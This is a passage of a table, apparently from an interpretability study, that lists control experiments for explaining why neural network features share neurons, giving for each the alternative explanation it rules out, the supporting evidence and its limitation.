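| Untrained baseline | Learning as the reason for a high score | Matched untrained networks score just as high | Doesn't show why features share |
| Crossed runs | Starting weights or data order as the deciding factor | The same pairs share after that source changes | Needs many runs and a record of the pairs |
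| Width sweep | A simple shortage of neurons | Features still share when neurons outnumber them | Requires a known number of features |
| Recurring pairs | Chance, for the pairs that recur | Pairs recur more often than shuffled features do | Doesn't separate data from architecture |
| Neuron duplication | Data that favour sharing | The features separate and the loss doesn't rise | Needs an unused neuron and repeated attempts |
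| Changed co-occurrence | Co-occurrence as the cause | Sharing stays the same over a wide range of overlap | Editing real data changes other things too |
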